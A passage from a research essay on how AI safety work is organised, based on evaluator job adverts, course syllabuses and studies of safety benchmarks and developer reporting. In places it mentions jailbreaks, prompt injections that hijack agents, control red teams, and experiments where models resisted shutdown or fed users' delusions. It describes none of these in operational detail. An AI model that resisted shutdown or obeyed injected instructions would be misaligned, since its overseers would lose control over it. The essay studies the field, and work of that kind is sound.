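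A second coder might count everything needed to carry out and report an evaluation as measuring. METR's project management and all of Gray Swan's work would then count as measuring, and the measuring total would rise to 24 duties. A third coder might count a duty as fixing whenever its stated aim is to defend or improve an AI system. The UK institute's reports for safeguard developers would then count as fixing, the measuring total would fall to 13, and the fixing total would rise from 2 to 9.

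| Employer | Duties | Measuring, by first activity | Measuring, if all support for tests counts | Measuring, if any aim to improve safety counts as fixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | 5 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| AI Security Institute | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Anthropic | 7 | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| Gray Swan | 6 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| OpenAI | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Google DeepMind | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 31 | 16 (52%) | 24 (77%) | 13 (42%) |

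The share of measuring work ranges from 42% to 77% depending on the coding rule, and each rule is defensible. Anyone who reports a single percentage for the whole field should therefore publish the rule with it.

The choice of advertisements matters just as much. Four of the six have "red team" or "evaluation" in the title, and under the first rule they supply 14 of the 16 measuring duties. The other two are from OpenAI and DeepMind, and only 2 of their 9 duties are measuring duties. They also show that companies still hire people to make models safer, as well as to test them.

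Counting duties also gives extra weight to employers who divide the same work into more items. Anthropic splits adversarial testing into several duties, while OpenAI sometimes combines different kinds of work in one. In OpenAI's *Researcher, Agent Safety, Training and Evaluations*, a single duty is to "train and evaluate" models so that AI agents take fewer harmful actions. A coder has to classify this as fixing or measuring, or split it in two. The advertisements also don't give the share of time that each duty takes. DeepMind's count is zero partly because assessing how a model might be misaligned appears in its description of the team but not in its list of duties.

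None of the 31 duties is to decide whether to release a model. The closest are setting research directions and contributing to guidelines. The UK institute says its findings inform companies' deployment decisions, and DeepMind's safety team advises executives, but the new recruits would supply evidence for decisions that other people make.

The coding also doesn't show which harms the work addresses. The AI Security Institute's 2026 advertisement for a *Research Engineer* on its Societal Impacts team covers crime, trust in information and psychological wellbeing. Its example projects are an experiment on how people interact with AI, a system for collecting data on AI agents, and evaluations of models for social risks. Nearly all of this work is measurement, but the topics are much broader than weapons and hacking. The post would therefore be evidence of narrowing in a count of evaluation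 jobs alone, but evidence against it in a count of topics alone.

Some employers also tell applicants that tests are not enough. OpenAI describes a data science job on its Preparedness team as going "beyond 'running evals'" because it includes building systems to monitor harm and improve safeguards. Google (2026) wanted a researcher to measure whether training makes models safer in deployment, "not just on benchmarks". Job postings don't show what the people hired actually do, but these two count against the idea that AI companies already equate safety with passing evaluations.

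### How the same jobs change over time

METR is a useful case because several of its old job advertisements survive. It began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, whose early recruits were to build capability evaluations. The centre wanted metrics that companies could tie commitments to, such as a promise not to train a larger model before meeting a safety threshold. An advertisement that METR published around late 2023 lists five duties, all of them measurement work: creating tasks, studying how to bring out a model's full abilities, running evaluations, improving tools and developing better procedures.

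By March 2026, METR had expanded what it measured. Its *Member of Technical Staff, Research* posting describes separate lines of work on what models can do, whether people can monitor them, and whether a model capable of catastrophic harm would be likely to cause it. A few months later, METR was "primarily hiring" people to run and improve its existing evaluations, and wanted skill in software engineering and execution more than in research science.

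METR was a measurement organisation from the start, so professionalization did not narrow its work, but its division of labour did change. Wilensky's theory predicts that an ambitious occupation will move from routine work towards judgement, whereas METR's recent hiring has moved partly towards routine work. METR also wants evaluators who have "great takes on what matters for risk" and can explain results to regulators. It may be giving routine work to newcomers while experienced staff do more of the interpretation, as happens in many established professions.

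Anthropic's advertisements show a change in entry requirements. Its *Staff Red Team Engineer, Safeguards*, from January 2026, lists the same seven duties as the July version. In January the company wanted experience of conventional security testing and did not mention jailbreaks. By July it required experience of jailbreaking models and of hunting for prompt injections, which are hidden instructions that hijack an AI agent, so fewer people were eligible. Only the January post is staff-level, so the difference may reflect the two jobs more than a change in the occupation.

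Formal barriers to entry remain low. None of the six employers requires a certificate in evaluation. OpenAI tells applicants for its agent safety job that they need no previous experience in safety, and Gray Swan counts competing in its contests as a plus. If professionalization is making evaluators think alike, it is probably through shared tools, contests and former employers, and not yet through licences.

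### How "red team" changed its meaning

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the term "red teaming" to a war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812. Blue pieces stood for Prussian forces and red pieces for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government in which a red team played the Soviet Union.

A red team's job later came to include criticising its own side. Israeli intelligence set up a unit to argue against prevailing assumptions after it failed to foresee the 1973 Yom Kippur War. The US military made similar changes after the 11 September 2001 attacks, and an army school at Fort Leavenworth began teaching officers to challenge assumptions and consider alternatives during planning. Such a red team could conclude that the whole plan was a mistake.

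Computer security developed its own version of red teaming. In the 1980s the US National Security Agency used red teams to look for weaknesses in classified systems by acting as attackers. Besides attacking software, security red teams now try to get into buildings and trick employees into giving them access, but they usually don't question the organisation's purpose.

With language models, the target of red teaming narrowed again. When ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, few people in AI knew the term "red teaming" unless they had worked in the military or security. Less than a year later, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to that time. Majumdar and colleagues quote one definition of red teaming, in which people interact with a language model to uncover incorrect or harmful behaviour. They object that this leaves out the product around the model,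 its users and the company that built it. They want red teams to start before anyone builds a system, by asking whether the problem needs AI at all, and to continue until the system is retired.

Red-team job titles in 2026 mostly refer to the narrower work of attacking AI systems and testing their safeguards. Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board* lists an "AI Red Teamer" job at Trajectory Labs that involves designing attacks and jailbreaks. It also lists jobs for an "AI Cyber Red Teamer" and members of a "Control Red Team". OpenAI's *Red Team Specialist* assesses what its models could do for real-world hackers and how its safeguards perform. Anthropic's equivalent job is closer to traditional security work because it covers payment fraud, manipulated accounts and attacks that combine several weaknesses in a product. None of the three red-team jobs coded above includes challenging a decision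 to build or release a model.

This is good evidence that a word's meaning has narrowed, but weaker evidence about the cause. Red teams played the enemy long before anyone trained them to question their own side's plans, so attacking a model is in one sense a return to the original role. They had also moved from testing plans to testing computer systems decades before AI evaluation became an occupation, so AI companies borrowed a title that security specialists had already changed. The later narrowing of the target from an organisation to a model's answers fits the thesis better. But companies also had an obvious reason of their own to prefer testers who look for faults in a product over testers who question whether to make it.

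### Which OpenAI jobs count as safety jobs

Job boards also influence what people count as safety work by choosing which jobs to list. In July 2024 the forum user Raemon (2024) argued in *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board* that the non-profit should stop sending people to the company. Raemon accused OpenAI of recklessness and manipulation, citing its failure to give a long-term safety team the computing power it had promised, and agreements that discouraged former employees from criticising it. Raemon accepted that some people might do useful work there, but thought they would need unusual skill and knowledge of the company, which a public job board could not select for.

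The head of the job board replied that a listing was not an endorsement, and that the board existed to help people work on important problems or gain the experience to do so. The board had already become stricter about OpenAI. It now listed only OpenAI jobs in information security or direct safety work, and rejected some that OpenAI presented as related to safety.

To tell the difference from outside, the head of the job board relied largely on OpenAI's descriptions of its teams, and did not expect these to be outright lies. Raemon answered that a company could describe a job honestly by its own definition of "alignment" and still be hiring someone to make its products more capable. Raemon put the chance that this was true of one advertised alignment job at 60%, and asked what evidence would persuade the board to remove the listing.

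Other participants proposed different tests. One said a job is a genuine safety role only if any qualified person who took it would advance safety faster than AI capabilities, and thought OpenAI had almost no such jobs. Another replied that published research motivated by catastrophic risk is reasonably called safety research whether or not OpenAI ever uses it. Readers of a job posting can't observe the consequences that the first test depends on. The purpose of the work, which the second test uses, is easier to find out but also easier for a company to fake.

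People in the exchange disagreed about whether to trust OpenAI and which work reduces catastrophic risk, but almost nobody argued about whether the work was measurable. This is what one would expect if the movement concerned with existential risk, rather than the evaluation profession, were setting the boundary. In a partial exception, the head of the job board was comfortable recommending the Preparedness team, which tracks catastrophic risks from new models, but thought the board might need to be more selective about the Safety Systems team, where safety could blend into product work. Outsiders may find it easier to vouch for a team with a clear testing role.

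80,000 Hours kept listing OpenAI jobs on its job board and reworded the disclaimers beside them. It also adopted a stricter rule for which OpenAI jobs to list, which makes its statistics harder to interpret. It later reported fewer safety-relevant postings at OpenAI over the previous year, which could reflect the company's hiring, the board's new standard or both. The rule probably also raised information security's share of postings at AI companies, which was 48.7%, because the board kept OpenAI's information-security jobs while removing other OpenAI jobs. The rule can't explain most of that figure, since the share was 45.5% at Anthropic, and the board had announced no such restriction for Anthropic jobs.

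## Courses and fellowships

Employers seldom require evaluators to have certificates, so short courses and fellowships are the closest thing the occupation has to a training school. Their syllabuses show what newcomers learn to count as safety work before they apply for jobs. Enough old versions are still available to show how the teaching has changed.

BlueDot Impact, a London-based non-profit, runs free online courses in which groups of about eight people discuss readings. It has trained more than 10,000 people since 2022, according to *Technical AI Safety*, the page for its technical course. ARENA, also in London, is a full-time programme of about five weeks that teaches people to build, train and study AI models. MATS is a research fellowship that matches applicants with mentors from AI companies and research organisations. Some people take these in sequence, and BlueDot Impact designed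 its technical course partly to make participants strong candidates for fellowships such as ARENA and MATS.

### What the courses teach

The longest series of past syllabuses comes from a course that the AI researcher Richard Ngo designed for Effective Altruism Cambridge, the group that BlueDot Impact grew out of. *AGI safety fundamentals curriculum and application* (2021) contains an early outline, and Ngo's *AGI Safety Fundamentals alignment curriculum* is the 2022 version. BlueDot Impact's *Template Session Plan* (2024) covers a successor course, and TAISI, an AI safety group in Toronto, used a nearly identical version of a later syllabus in autumn 2025. The University of Chicago's *Course roadmap* describes a 2026 course on language models with five lectures on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend.

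The table sorts units by what a student should mainly know or be able to do afterwards. "Measurement" covers designing, running and interpreting tests of AI systems. "Mechanisms and theory" covers how models work, why they might go wrong, and how developers can train or control them. The next column covers companies, governments and law, and the one after it covers AI's effects on users, workers and the public. "Other" covers careers advice, mixed units and uses of AI. The counts leave out optional introductions and project weeks.

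| Course | Units | Measurement | Mechanisms and theory | Organisations and institutions | Effects on people | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge course, 2021 | 7 weeks | 0 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cambridge course, 2022 | 7 weeks | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| BlueDot Impact, March 2024 | 7 sessions | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| TAISI, autumn 2025 | 8 weeks | 0 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| BlueDot Impact, 2026 | 6 units | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
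| ARENA, 2023 | 3 chapters | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ARENA, 2026 | 4 chapters | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| University of Chicago, 2026 | 18 lectures | 0 | 13 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Mechanisms and theory dominate all eight syllabuses, and measurement never makes up more than a quarter of the units. If evaluation is crowding out other safety work, it isn't by taking up most of the syllabus. However, none of the three 2026 courses has a unit mainly about institutions or about AI's effects on people. The sample is small, and five of the eight syllabuses belong to a single line of courses.

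Counting whole units is also crude. Based on the times in BlueDot Impact's *Unit 1*, which outlines the current course, the evaluations unit takes 2 hours 40 minutes if a student studies one company's testing, or 24% of the time for the four units on safety methods. One hour of the evaluations unit covers how Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta tests its models, and another coder might count that hour as teaching about institutions.

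In *I tried out "ARENA," a free curriculum for learning AI safety*, Kaieda (2026) counts 27 sets of exercises after ARENA's introductory chapter. Twelve are on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and five each are on reinforcement learning (training a model through rewards), evaluations, and "alignment science". Evaluations therefore make up 19% of the sets. In the evaluations week, students build a threat model, use a language model to generate test questions, learn the UK institute's Inspect software, and make AI agents to test.

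Two of the alignment science sets also involve testing how models behave, and counting them raises the share of measurement to 26%. *New ARENA material*, a 2026 announcement of the new exercises, describes both. One set teaches students to question a test as well as run it. They examine experiments in which a model took steps to avoid being switched off before it had finished its tasks, and work out whether the behaviour was misaligned or had a more innocent explanation, such as the model being stupid.

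The other set begins with a study of "AI psychosis", in which chatbots encourage a user's delusions. Students use a second AI model to play the user, then build a simple version of Petri, a tool that uses one AI to probe another. AI psychosis is the clearest case in ARENA's syllabus of a harm to users' mental health, and students study it by testing a model's replies, with no human participants. This somewhat supports the idea that harms enter the field once somebody finds a way to test for them. The exercise teaches students how a chatbot responds to someone who seems delusional, but not how often people become unwell or what helps them.

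University teaching varies more than the table shows. In *AI Safety Course Intro Blog* (2025), the computer scientist Boaz Barak says his course will focus on "measurement and scale". His reason is that AI researchers have repeatedly improved whatever they could measure. He adds that safety is harder to measure than most things, because it can depend on worst-case behaviour and on interactions among many people and AI systems. *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), from the student group MAIA at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has a wider range. It covers evidence of misalignment, threat models, technical methods and AI policy over eight weeks. Participants have no assignments outside the weekly meetings, so the topics don't have to be easy to mark.

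### How the reading lists changed

Both ARENA and the Cambridge line of courses added evaluation late. O'Rourke and McDougall's review of ARENA's summer 2023 run describes chapters on interpretability, reinforcement learning and training large models across many processors, but none on evaluation. In September 2024, ARENA added a week on evaluation because "evals have become a crucial field of AI safety" and its staff knew of no good teaching materials for it.

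Evaluation jobs already existed by then. An evaluations team at OpenAI had hired someone from ARENA's 2023 run who had not taken an evaluations week. ARENA was therefore responding to an occupation that employers had already created. Wilensky found the same order in older professions, where jobs came before schools. ARENA's syllabus can't have caused the original demand for evaluators, although it may now help maintain the supply of them.

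The Cambridge course dropped some topics as it added others. In 2021 it spent a full week on governance and half a week on agent foundations, the mathematical study of how an agent should reason about a world that contains it. In 2022, Ngo put both into one week with careers advice. Reynolds records in *AI Safety Summary (Q1 2023 Cohort)* that by early 2023 the course offered them as alternatives, with governance as the default. In March 2024, BlueDot Impact had a session on "technical governance approaches" but none named after agent foundations. Its 2026 technical course has a unit on evaluations but no separate unit on governance or agent foundations.

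Session titles show when evaluation got its own unit, but the topic may have entered the course earlier, since a session on technical governance might well have included readings on it.

The readings show a related shift from arguments about future machines to experiments on existing ones. In 2021 and 2022, students read a chapter of *Superintelligence* (2014) in which Nick Bostrom argues that almost any goal would give an advanced AI reasons to seek power and preserve itself. BlueDot Impact's *Unit 3* now assigns a paper on AI models that resisted shutdown in tests. As its title indicates, the paper examines whether the models were preserving themselves or had received ambiguous instructions.

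Both readings are about the same danger. Bostrom had no models to test, so the newer list partly reflects scientific progress, which is one of the rival explanations for a preference for measurable work. But he also meant his argument to apply to systems that have behaved well so far, and a student who reads only the experiments may never come across it.

The move towards experiments also began before evaluation was a common job. Between 2021 and 2022, Ngo replaced a theoretical paper on how trained systems might acquire unintended goals with one that reports experiments on the problem, keeping the older paper as optional reading. The course had no unit on measurement, but its 2022 exercises asked students how they might test whether a language model had learned a goal that would make it go wrong in new situations.

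At that stage a single person could change what newcomers read, so this kind of influence doesn't require a profession. In 2021, a former participant complained that the compulsory readings for one week assumed advanced AI would pursue large-scale goals. According to the replies below *AGI safety fundamentals curriculum and application*, the course's designer agreed and swapped in a different text. About 150 people had taken part in the most recent cohort, so the designer's view of the field reached many of its new members.

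### Why teachers prefer some topics

Teachers have practical reasons for choosing problems with clear results. O'Rourke and McDougall write that interpretability took up so much of ARENA in 2023 because it "has good feedback loops", needs little prior knowledge or computing power, and offers many open problems. A beginner can change a piece of code, see at once whether it worked, and perhaps discover something new within a few weeks.

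The way ARENA produces its exercises strengthens this preference. *How ARENA course material gets made* describes a method in which the author replicates research and then divides the code into exercises that each test one idea. Students learn what their code should do from automatic tests. The method works for any paper whose results a student can reproduce on a computer, but it wouldn't work for a study of how hospital staff respond when an AI system gives them bad advice.

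Short projects also favour work that builds on existing tools. In BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety Project Sprint*, participants spend 25 hours extending a paper or improving research code, then publish their work. Past participants have reproduced METR's findings and replicated evaluations using Inspect. BlueDot Impact's *Sitemap* (2026) lists projects on a benchmark for moral sycophancy (telling users they are in the right), on AI persuasion, and on how a model reasons internally. People who can't program may write an essay instead. MATS similarly expects each fellow in *Systems Security* to produce something concrete, such as a security audit or a prototype defence.

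These limits make sense for training. A beginner who spends five weeks on a grand theory of AI governance may produce nothing a supervisor can judge, whereas a supervisor can tell even from a failed replication whether the person can do careful work. But people may keep choosing problems of the same size once they have jobs and more time. Longer placements could reduce this risk. MATS's *Autumn 2026* page reports that, in recent cohorts, about 80% of fellows who applied for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months received one.

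Participants can prefer checkable exercises without preferring evaluation. Those in ARENA's mid-2026 cohort said they took longer to learn whether they were on the right track in the evaluations exercises than in earlier ones. Some wanted clearer guidance on what separates a strong evaluation from a weak one, including how to choose baselines and judge statistical significance. Only 1 of the 26 named evaluations as their favourite part of the curriculum, while 9 chose interpretability and 8 chose reinforcement learning. ARENA found that 4 of 29 in the previous cohort chose evaluations and 15 chose interpretability.

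The mid-2026 participants also judged evaluation the easiest part to learn alone. They thought they would have needed 1.3 weeks to reach the same level without the programme, compared with 3.3 weeks for reinforcement learning. By Wilensky's standard, skills that outsiders can learn this easily are a poor basis for a profession.

The best direct evidence that teaching shapes the field concerns interpretability. O'Rourke and McDougall, two ARENA organisers, thought interpretability was popular with new researchers partly because programmes like theirs had produced so much material on it. They planned to make ARENA more balanced by covering other kinds of safety research. Their opinion is not backed by data on what their students did later, but evaluation could become popular in the same way now that good materials exist for it.

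### Who gets through

ARENA chooses people who seem likely to work on AI safety instead of general AI development, and who have technical ability, especially in Python. Applicants take a coding test and then have an interview. In the previous round, the test consisted of short puzzles like those software companies use in interviews. The mid-2026 programme attracted 571 applications, up from about 370 for the round before. ARENA has given both 30 and 35 as the number of people it accepted, so the acceptance rate was 5 or 6%.

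Twelve of the 26 people who finished had doctorates or were studying for them, and eight were already in AI safety jobs or fellowships. They came from fields as different as epidemiology and particle physics. The coding test therefore does not keep out people with other expertise who can program. But someone who understands courts or hospitals and can't write Python will probably fail the test before anyone considers that knowledge.

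MATS has different tests for different kinds of work. All applicants take a 20-minute reasoning test covering numbers, probability and spatial problems. Empirical-track applicants then take one or two standard assessments of research taste and technical skill, including a coding test of three to five hours. Applicants in the other six tracks skip this stage and go straight to choosing research streams. Mentors review the remaining applicants, often with interviews and further tests, and rank those they want. Individual mentors therefore have more say over who enters policy or theory than over who enters the empirical track.

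BlueDot Impact is less strict about who can join its project course. It says it looks for drive instead of an impressive CV, and that some of its most successful participants have been teachers, policymakers and community leaders. For its technical course, though, it expects a basic understanding of how developers train language models. Some experienced professionals who try to move into AI safety from government or business complain that recruiters value participation in recognised programmes more than experience elsewhere. If they are right, a place on a recognised course helps candidates even when they don't need what it teaches.

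Placement figures show that graduates find work, but not how much the training helped them. MATS reports that 75% of its pre-2026 alumni work in "AI alignment, transparency, and security", but doesn't break this down by type of job. Six of ARENA's 26 mid-2026 participants finished with a full-time job in AI safety or alignment due to start within four months, but all six had their offers before the programme began. Another six were in hiring processes, two of which came through ARENA or its shared office.

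Programmes that judge themselves by job placements have a reason to teach what employers want. When recruiters from OpenAI and Anthropic asked about promising participants in 2023, O'Rourke and McDougall took this as a sign that ARENA was teaching the right skills. ARENA later planned to hire someone to make sure it kept teaching "the most in-demand skills for impactful AI safety work". One participant in 2026 wondered whether the programme should spend less time on interpretability because the industry's priorities were shifting.

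That suggests evaluation was added more because of commercial demand than because of professionalization. A programme that follows demand will teach evaluation only as long as employers want evaluators. An established profession would be more likely to require a core of knowledge whatever the market wanted, just as medical schools teach anatomy to future psychiatrists.

### Governance, theory and safety engineering

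Newcomers can still study governance. BlueDot Impact offers a 25-hour course on governing advanced AI and another of the same length on AI strategy, including the incentives behind AI development. It strongly recommends taking the strategy course before the technical one but doesn't require it. People who take all three will learn more about institutions than anyone did from a single week in 2021, but those who take only the technical course may learn less.

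This resembles the division of labour that Abbott's theory predicts, and it may produce evaluators who know less about governance than their predecessors. However, several of ARENA's 2023 participants left more interested in governance than when they arrived. This surprised the organisers, who considered adding reading groups and speakers on policy.

MATS is even broader. *Find your fit in AI safety research* sorts MATS's research streams for early 2027 into seven tracks, with some streams in more than one. Of the 62 distinct streams, 37 are in the empirical track, 12 in policy and governance, 9 in biosecurity, 7 in strategy and forecasting, 7 in founding and field-building, 6 in theory, and 4 in systems security. In its call for autumn applicants, MATS (2026) introduced two new tracks, including the one for people who want to start organisations.

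The empirical track still influences the others, since it shares four of the six theory streams and seven of the nine biosecurity streams. It covers interpretability, methods for controlling unreliable AI, evaluations and red teaming. MATS's overview lists mentors instead of topics, so it doesn't show how many fellows will work mainly on evaluation. If all such work were in the empirical track, at most 60% of the streams could be mainly about evaluation, and the real share is probably much lower.

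Safety engineering gets less attention than governance. The Center for AI Safety's textbook course draws on safety engineering, economics and machine learning. BlueDot Impact's March 2024 course had students research a complex software failure and discuss how similar failures might affect a society that relied on AI. In the same session, students imagined having 24 hours before a company released a powerful AI model. The company's own tests had found that the model usually did what people wanted, but jailbreaks still worked. Students had to decide who could stop the release and how, which is a different skill from running the tests.

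Teaching on evaluation includes doubts about it. BlueDot Impact's current unit begins with an essay called *We need a Science of Evals*, and its optional readings include an article on whether AI companies' biological tests measure the risk of someone developing a bioweapon. Students who do this reading encounter serious objections to safety tests before they apply for their first job running them.

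## What published evaluations cover and omit

Job postings and syllabuses describe the work that employers want done and teachers prepare students for. Publications come closer to showing what evaluators and developers have done. Researchers have counted safety benchmarks, academic papers about harm from AI, and the test results that companies release with new models.

### How benchmarks turn harms into scores

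Yu, Engelmann and colleagues reviewed 210 benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026). They searched preprints and machine-learning, language and AI ethics conferences for papers that mention benchmarks together with words such as "safety", "bias" or "red teaming". They used Harding and Kirk-Giannini's broad definition of AI safety, so they included benchmarks for racial bias as well as for dangerous instructions.

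The 210 benchmarks were sorted by how well people already understood the risk. Of these, 170 test for a known kind of harm in a predetermined way, for example with a fixed list of jailbreaks. Another 33 look for new versions of an expected danger, often by using software to generate fresh attacks. Five deal with problems that machine-learning researchers know well but safety testers tend to overlook, such as models performing worse on data unlike their training data. Only two look for harms that nobody had anticipated.

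The dominance of known harms is partly to be expected, because a benchmark's tasks are fixed and its makers usually have a harm in mind when they write them. Open-ended red teaming is a better way to find unexpected harms. The sorting also ignores subject matter. The 170 can include benchmarks for both hiring bias and bioweapons, so this figure doesn't show that evaluators neglect social harms.

The review's discussion of one benchmark, AIR 2024, provides better evidence about subject matter. AIR 2024 uses a list of risks compiled from 8 government regulations and 16 company policies. The broadest of three earlier benchmarks compared with this list covered 71% of its most detailed risk categories. The gaps included automated decision-making and discrimination against protected groups. This is close to the comparison needed to show that safety work is skewed, because the list comes from rules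 that governments and companies wrote for purposes other than testing. But AIR 2024 mainly measures how often a model refuses a single harmful request, so it could miss a model that refuses to help an employer discriminate but still ranks job applicants unfairly.

Benchmarks are more alike in how they score than in what they cover. According to Yu and colleagues, 166 of the 210 benchmarks (79%) rely mainly or entirely on binary results such as pass or fail. Only 36 distinguish between more and less severe harm, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for their scale. On a pass-or-fail benchmark, a model that tells one offensive joke could get the same score as one that gives a usable recipe for poison. 143 of the benchmarks test only a single exchange, although some harms develop over a long conversation.

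Yu and colleagues make ten recommendations. They want benchmark makers to state which risks they leave out (only 72 of the 210 do this) and to ask affected communities whether the test scenarios match harms they experience. They also recommend justifying severity scales, reporting uncertainty, and weighting results by how often people make each kind of request.

The review illustrates the weighting with an older model, Claude 3 Haiku. The model refused 80.6% of AIR 2024's requests for sexual content and 84.8% of those involving violence or extremism, so it looks about equally safe on both. In a large collection of real chatbot conversations, however, sexual content accounts for 5.9% of queries and violence or extremism for 0.8%. Multiplying each share by the proportion of requests the model didn't refuse, the review estimates that unrefused requests for sexual content make up about 1.2% of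 all queries, and those for violence or extremism 0.12%. (The review's main table swaps some of these figures, but its appendix has them right.) The estimate assumes that the model would refuse real requests as often as the benchmark's. It also measures only frequency, though helping with one terrorist attack could matter more than writing a great many erotic stories.

In a second example, Yu and colleagues considered severity and the number of users. They built a small benchmark on teenagers' mental health and tested models from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. In scenarios about suicide attempts, the ChatGPT and Claude models each fell short of a "good" standard 12.5% of the time. Yet Yu and colleagues estimated the potential harm from the ChatGPT model at about 14 times that from the Claude model, because far more teenagers use ChatGPT. They don't present this estimate as a count of teenagers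 harmed, and it depends on assumptions about how often teenagers seek such advice. But they got much of the information that pass rates omit from existing surveys, so evaluators could already produce results that are more informative about harm.

The review's percentages are approximate. Yu and colleagues read benchmarks until new ones stopped revealing new patterns, after about 160, and then continued to 210 to make sure. This is a good way to find recurring problems, but it doesn't produce a representative sample, and they describe their counts as indicative. The review supports the claim that benchmarks are skewed towards simple scores, but because it doesn't break the results down by year, it doesn't show whether the skew has grown as evaluation has become an occupation.

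### What developers report about social impact

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) tracks how social-impact reporting has changed over time. It examines 186 reports that developers released with their models and 248 later sources, most of them by outsiders, for coverage of seven topics: bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance across groups, environmental cost, privacy, financial cost, and the working conditions of people who prepare data and moderate content.

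Each report got a score from 0 to 3 on each topic. It got 0 if it didn't evaluate the topic, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for a concrete result with too little explanation of the method, and 3 for an account detailed enough to understand and put in context. For environmental and financial costs, a developer could also get 1 by giving technical details, such as chip type and running time, from which readers might estimate the cost. When two people scored the same 390 items, they gave the same score on 85% of them.

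Reuel and colleagues give an average of 0.77 for first-party reports and 2.64 for third-party evaluations. The first figure is higher than the 0.56 average in their quarterly table of release reports, apparently because it also includes evaluations that developers published later, which tended to be more thorough.

The comparison with outsiders is also uneven. Developers got 0 for every topic they ignored, while outsiders got scores only for topics they had chosen to study. Without the zeros, the release reports average about 1.7, which is still well below 2.64. Some of the remaining gap is probably because many of the outside sources are peer-reviewed papers, and reviewers expect a full account of the method. The scores also measure detail, not quality, so a thorough description of a bad test can get 3.

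About half of the 2,719 third-party results in the dataset concern sensitive content, and none concern data and moderation labour. Anyone with access to a model can check whether it produces hate speech, but an outsider can't easily find out what a contractor pays its moderators. Developers could find out, yet only 15 of their 186 reports (8%) mention this labour.

The table below combines the study's quarterly scores for release reports into longer periods, weighting each quarter by its number of reports. It leaves out ten reports from before 2022.

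| Topic | 2022 (17 reports) | 2023 (38) | 2024 (74) | January to June 2025 (36) | July to September 2025 (11) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 1.09 |
| Sensitive content | 1.12 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.64 | 1.36 |
| Unequal performance | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.82 |
| Environmental cost | 1.71 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| Privacy | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.11 | 0.64 |
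| Financial cost | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.31 | 0.55 |
| Data and moderation labour | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.00 |

Reporting on bias declined until mid-2025 and then recovered, and reporting on sensitive content followed a similar pattern. Privacy reporting rose slightly up to 2024, dropped in early 2025 and then increased sharply. The last period includes only 11 reports, so a few unusually detailed ones could account for these late increases. Environmental reporting did not recover. Reuel and colleagues date its decline from late 2023, but their figures show the largest drop between 2022 and 2023.

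Part of the overall decline may come from a change in which developers were releasing models, since some never reported much. But individual companies also cut back. Meta described its bias tests in detail for its early language models, but only vaguely for the most recent one in the study. Reuel and colleagues found similar declines at Google and Anthropic.

### Why environmental reporting fell

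In 2022, developers reported environmental impact in more detail than any of the other six topics, but they later reported much less. They clearly could measure it, since a developer can record which chips it used and for how long, and free software will estimate the emissions. Difficulty of measurement therefore can't explain the decline, although critics of evaluation often assume that it is why harms drop out of safety work.

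Developers face obstacles to reporting environmental impact. Emissions depend on where a data centre gets its electricity, and one interviewee complained that some computing providers won't reveal even a data centre's zip code. This would explain the decline in reporting only if the problem had become much worse after 2022, and it wouldn't explain the differences between developers. Meta averaged 2.75 out of 3 on environmental cost across its release reports, while Anthropic averaged 0. Academic developers averaged 1.50 and companies 0.59, although companies usually have more money and staff. Only eight reports were academic, but academic and non-profit developers also reported more on this topic in the study's statistical model.

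Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people about the gaps. Five worked at companies, two at non-profits, two at universities and one at a civil-society organisation. One company employee called the environment "a touchy subject" and said that companies stay silent to avoid looking bad. Another said that their company gives bias reasonable consideration but downplays it because of the political climate, and that evaluations often happen only when they help sell the product, affect business metrics or are required.

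Other interviewees attributed the gaps to the difficulty of measurement. A university evaluator said that bias depends so much on context that no evaluations exist for it. This is hard to take literally, because the dataset contains 465 third-party results on bias, and developers had published their own. A startup employee argued more plausibly that sensitive content gets attention because people know how to define and measure it, while the other topics are nebulous.

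The popularity of sensitive content as an evaluation topic fits both explanations. Hate speech is comparatively easy to test for, but as the university evaluator pointed out, it is also what companies most fear for their reputation. Environmental impact is a better test of the two explanations because it is fairly easy to estimate but embarrassing to disclose. If measurability decided what companies report, they should have kept reporting it.

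Labour may be a similar case. Reuel and colleagues attribute its absence from published evaluations partly to a lack of reliable methods, but their appendix lists three sets of standards for this kind of work, including the Oxford Internet Institute's Fairwork principles. A company could at least report how many people labelled its data, in which countries they worked and how much they were paid.

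None of the interviewees quoted in the study blames evaluators' training or professional standards, and the largest drop in environmental reporting began before the UK founded its institute in November 2023. Both facts favour commercial and political explanations over professionalization. But the study can't show whether the growth of dangerous-capability testing displaced evaluations of social impacts. Reuel and colleagues left out joint evaluations with the UK institute and the independent evaluators METR and Apollo Research because these dealt with subjects such as biosecurity. A test would require counting both kinds of evaluation for the same models.

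### Who studies the neglected harms

Much of the research on labour, bias and the environment is done by people who call their field AI ethics. Abbott's theory suggests that evaluators could neglect these harms while others still study them. Whether AI safety as a whole has narrowed therefore depends partly on how separate it is from AI ethics.

Roytburg and Miller, in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, mapped who writes papers with whom. They used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 papers on AI safety or ethics from 102,329 papers at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. By their keywords, 2,874 were purely about safety, 2,959 purely about ethics, and 609 mixed, so ethics research was clearly still appearing at the main conferences.

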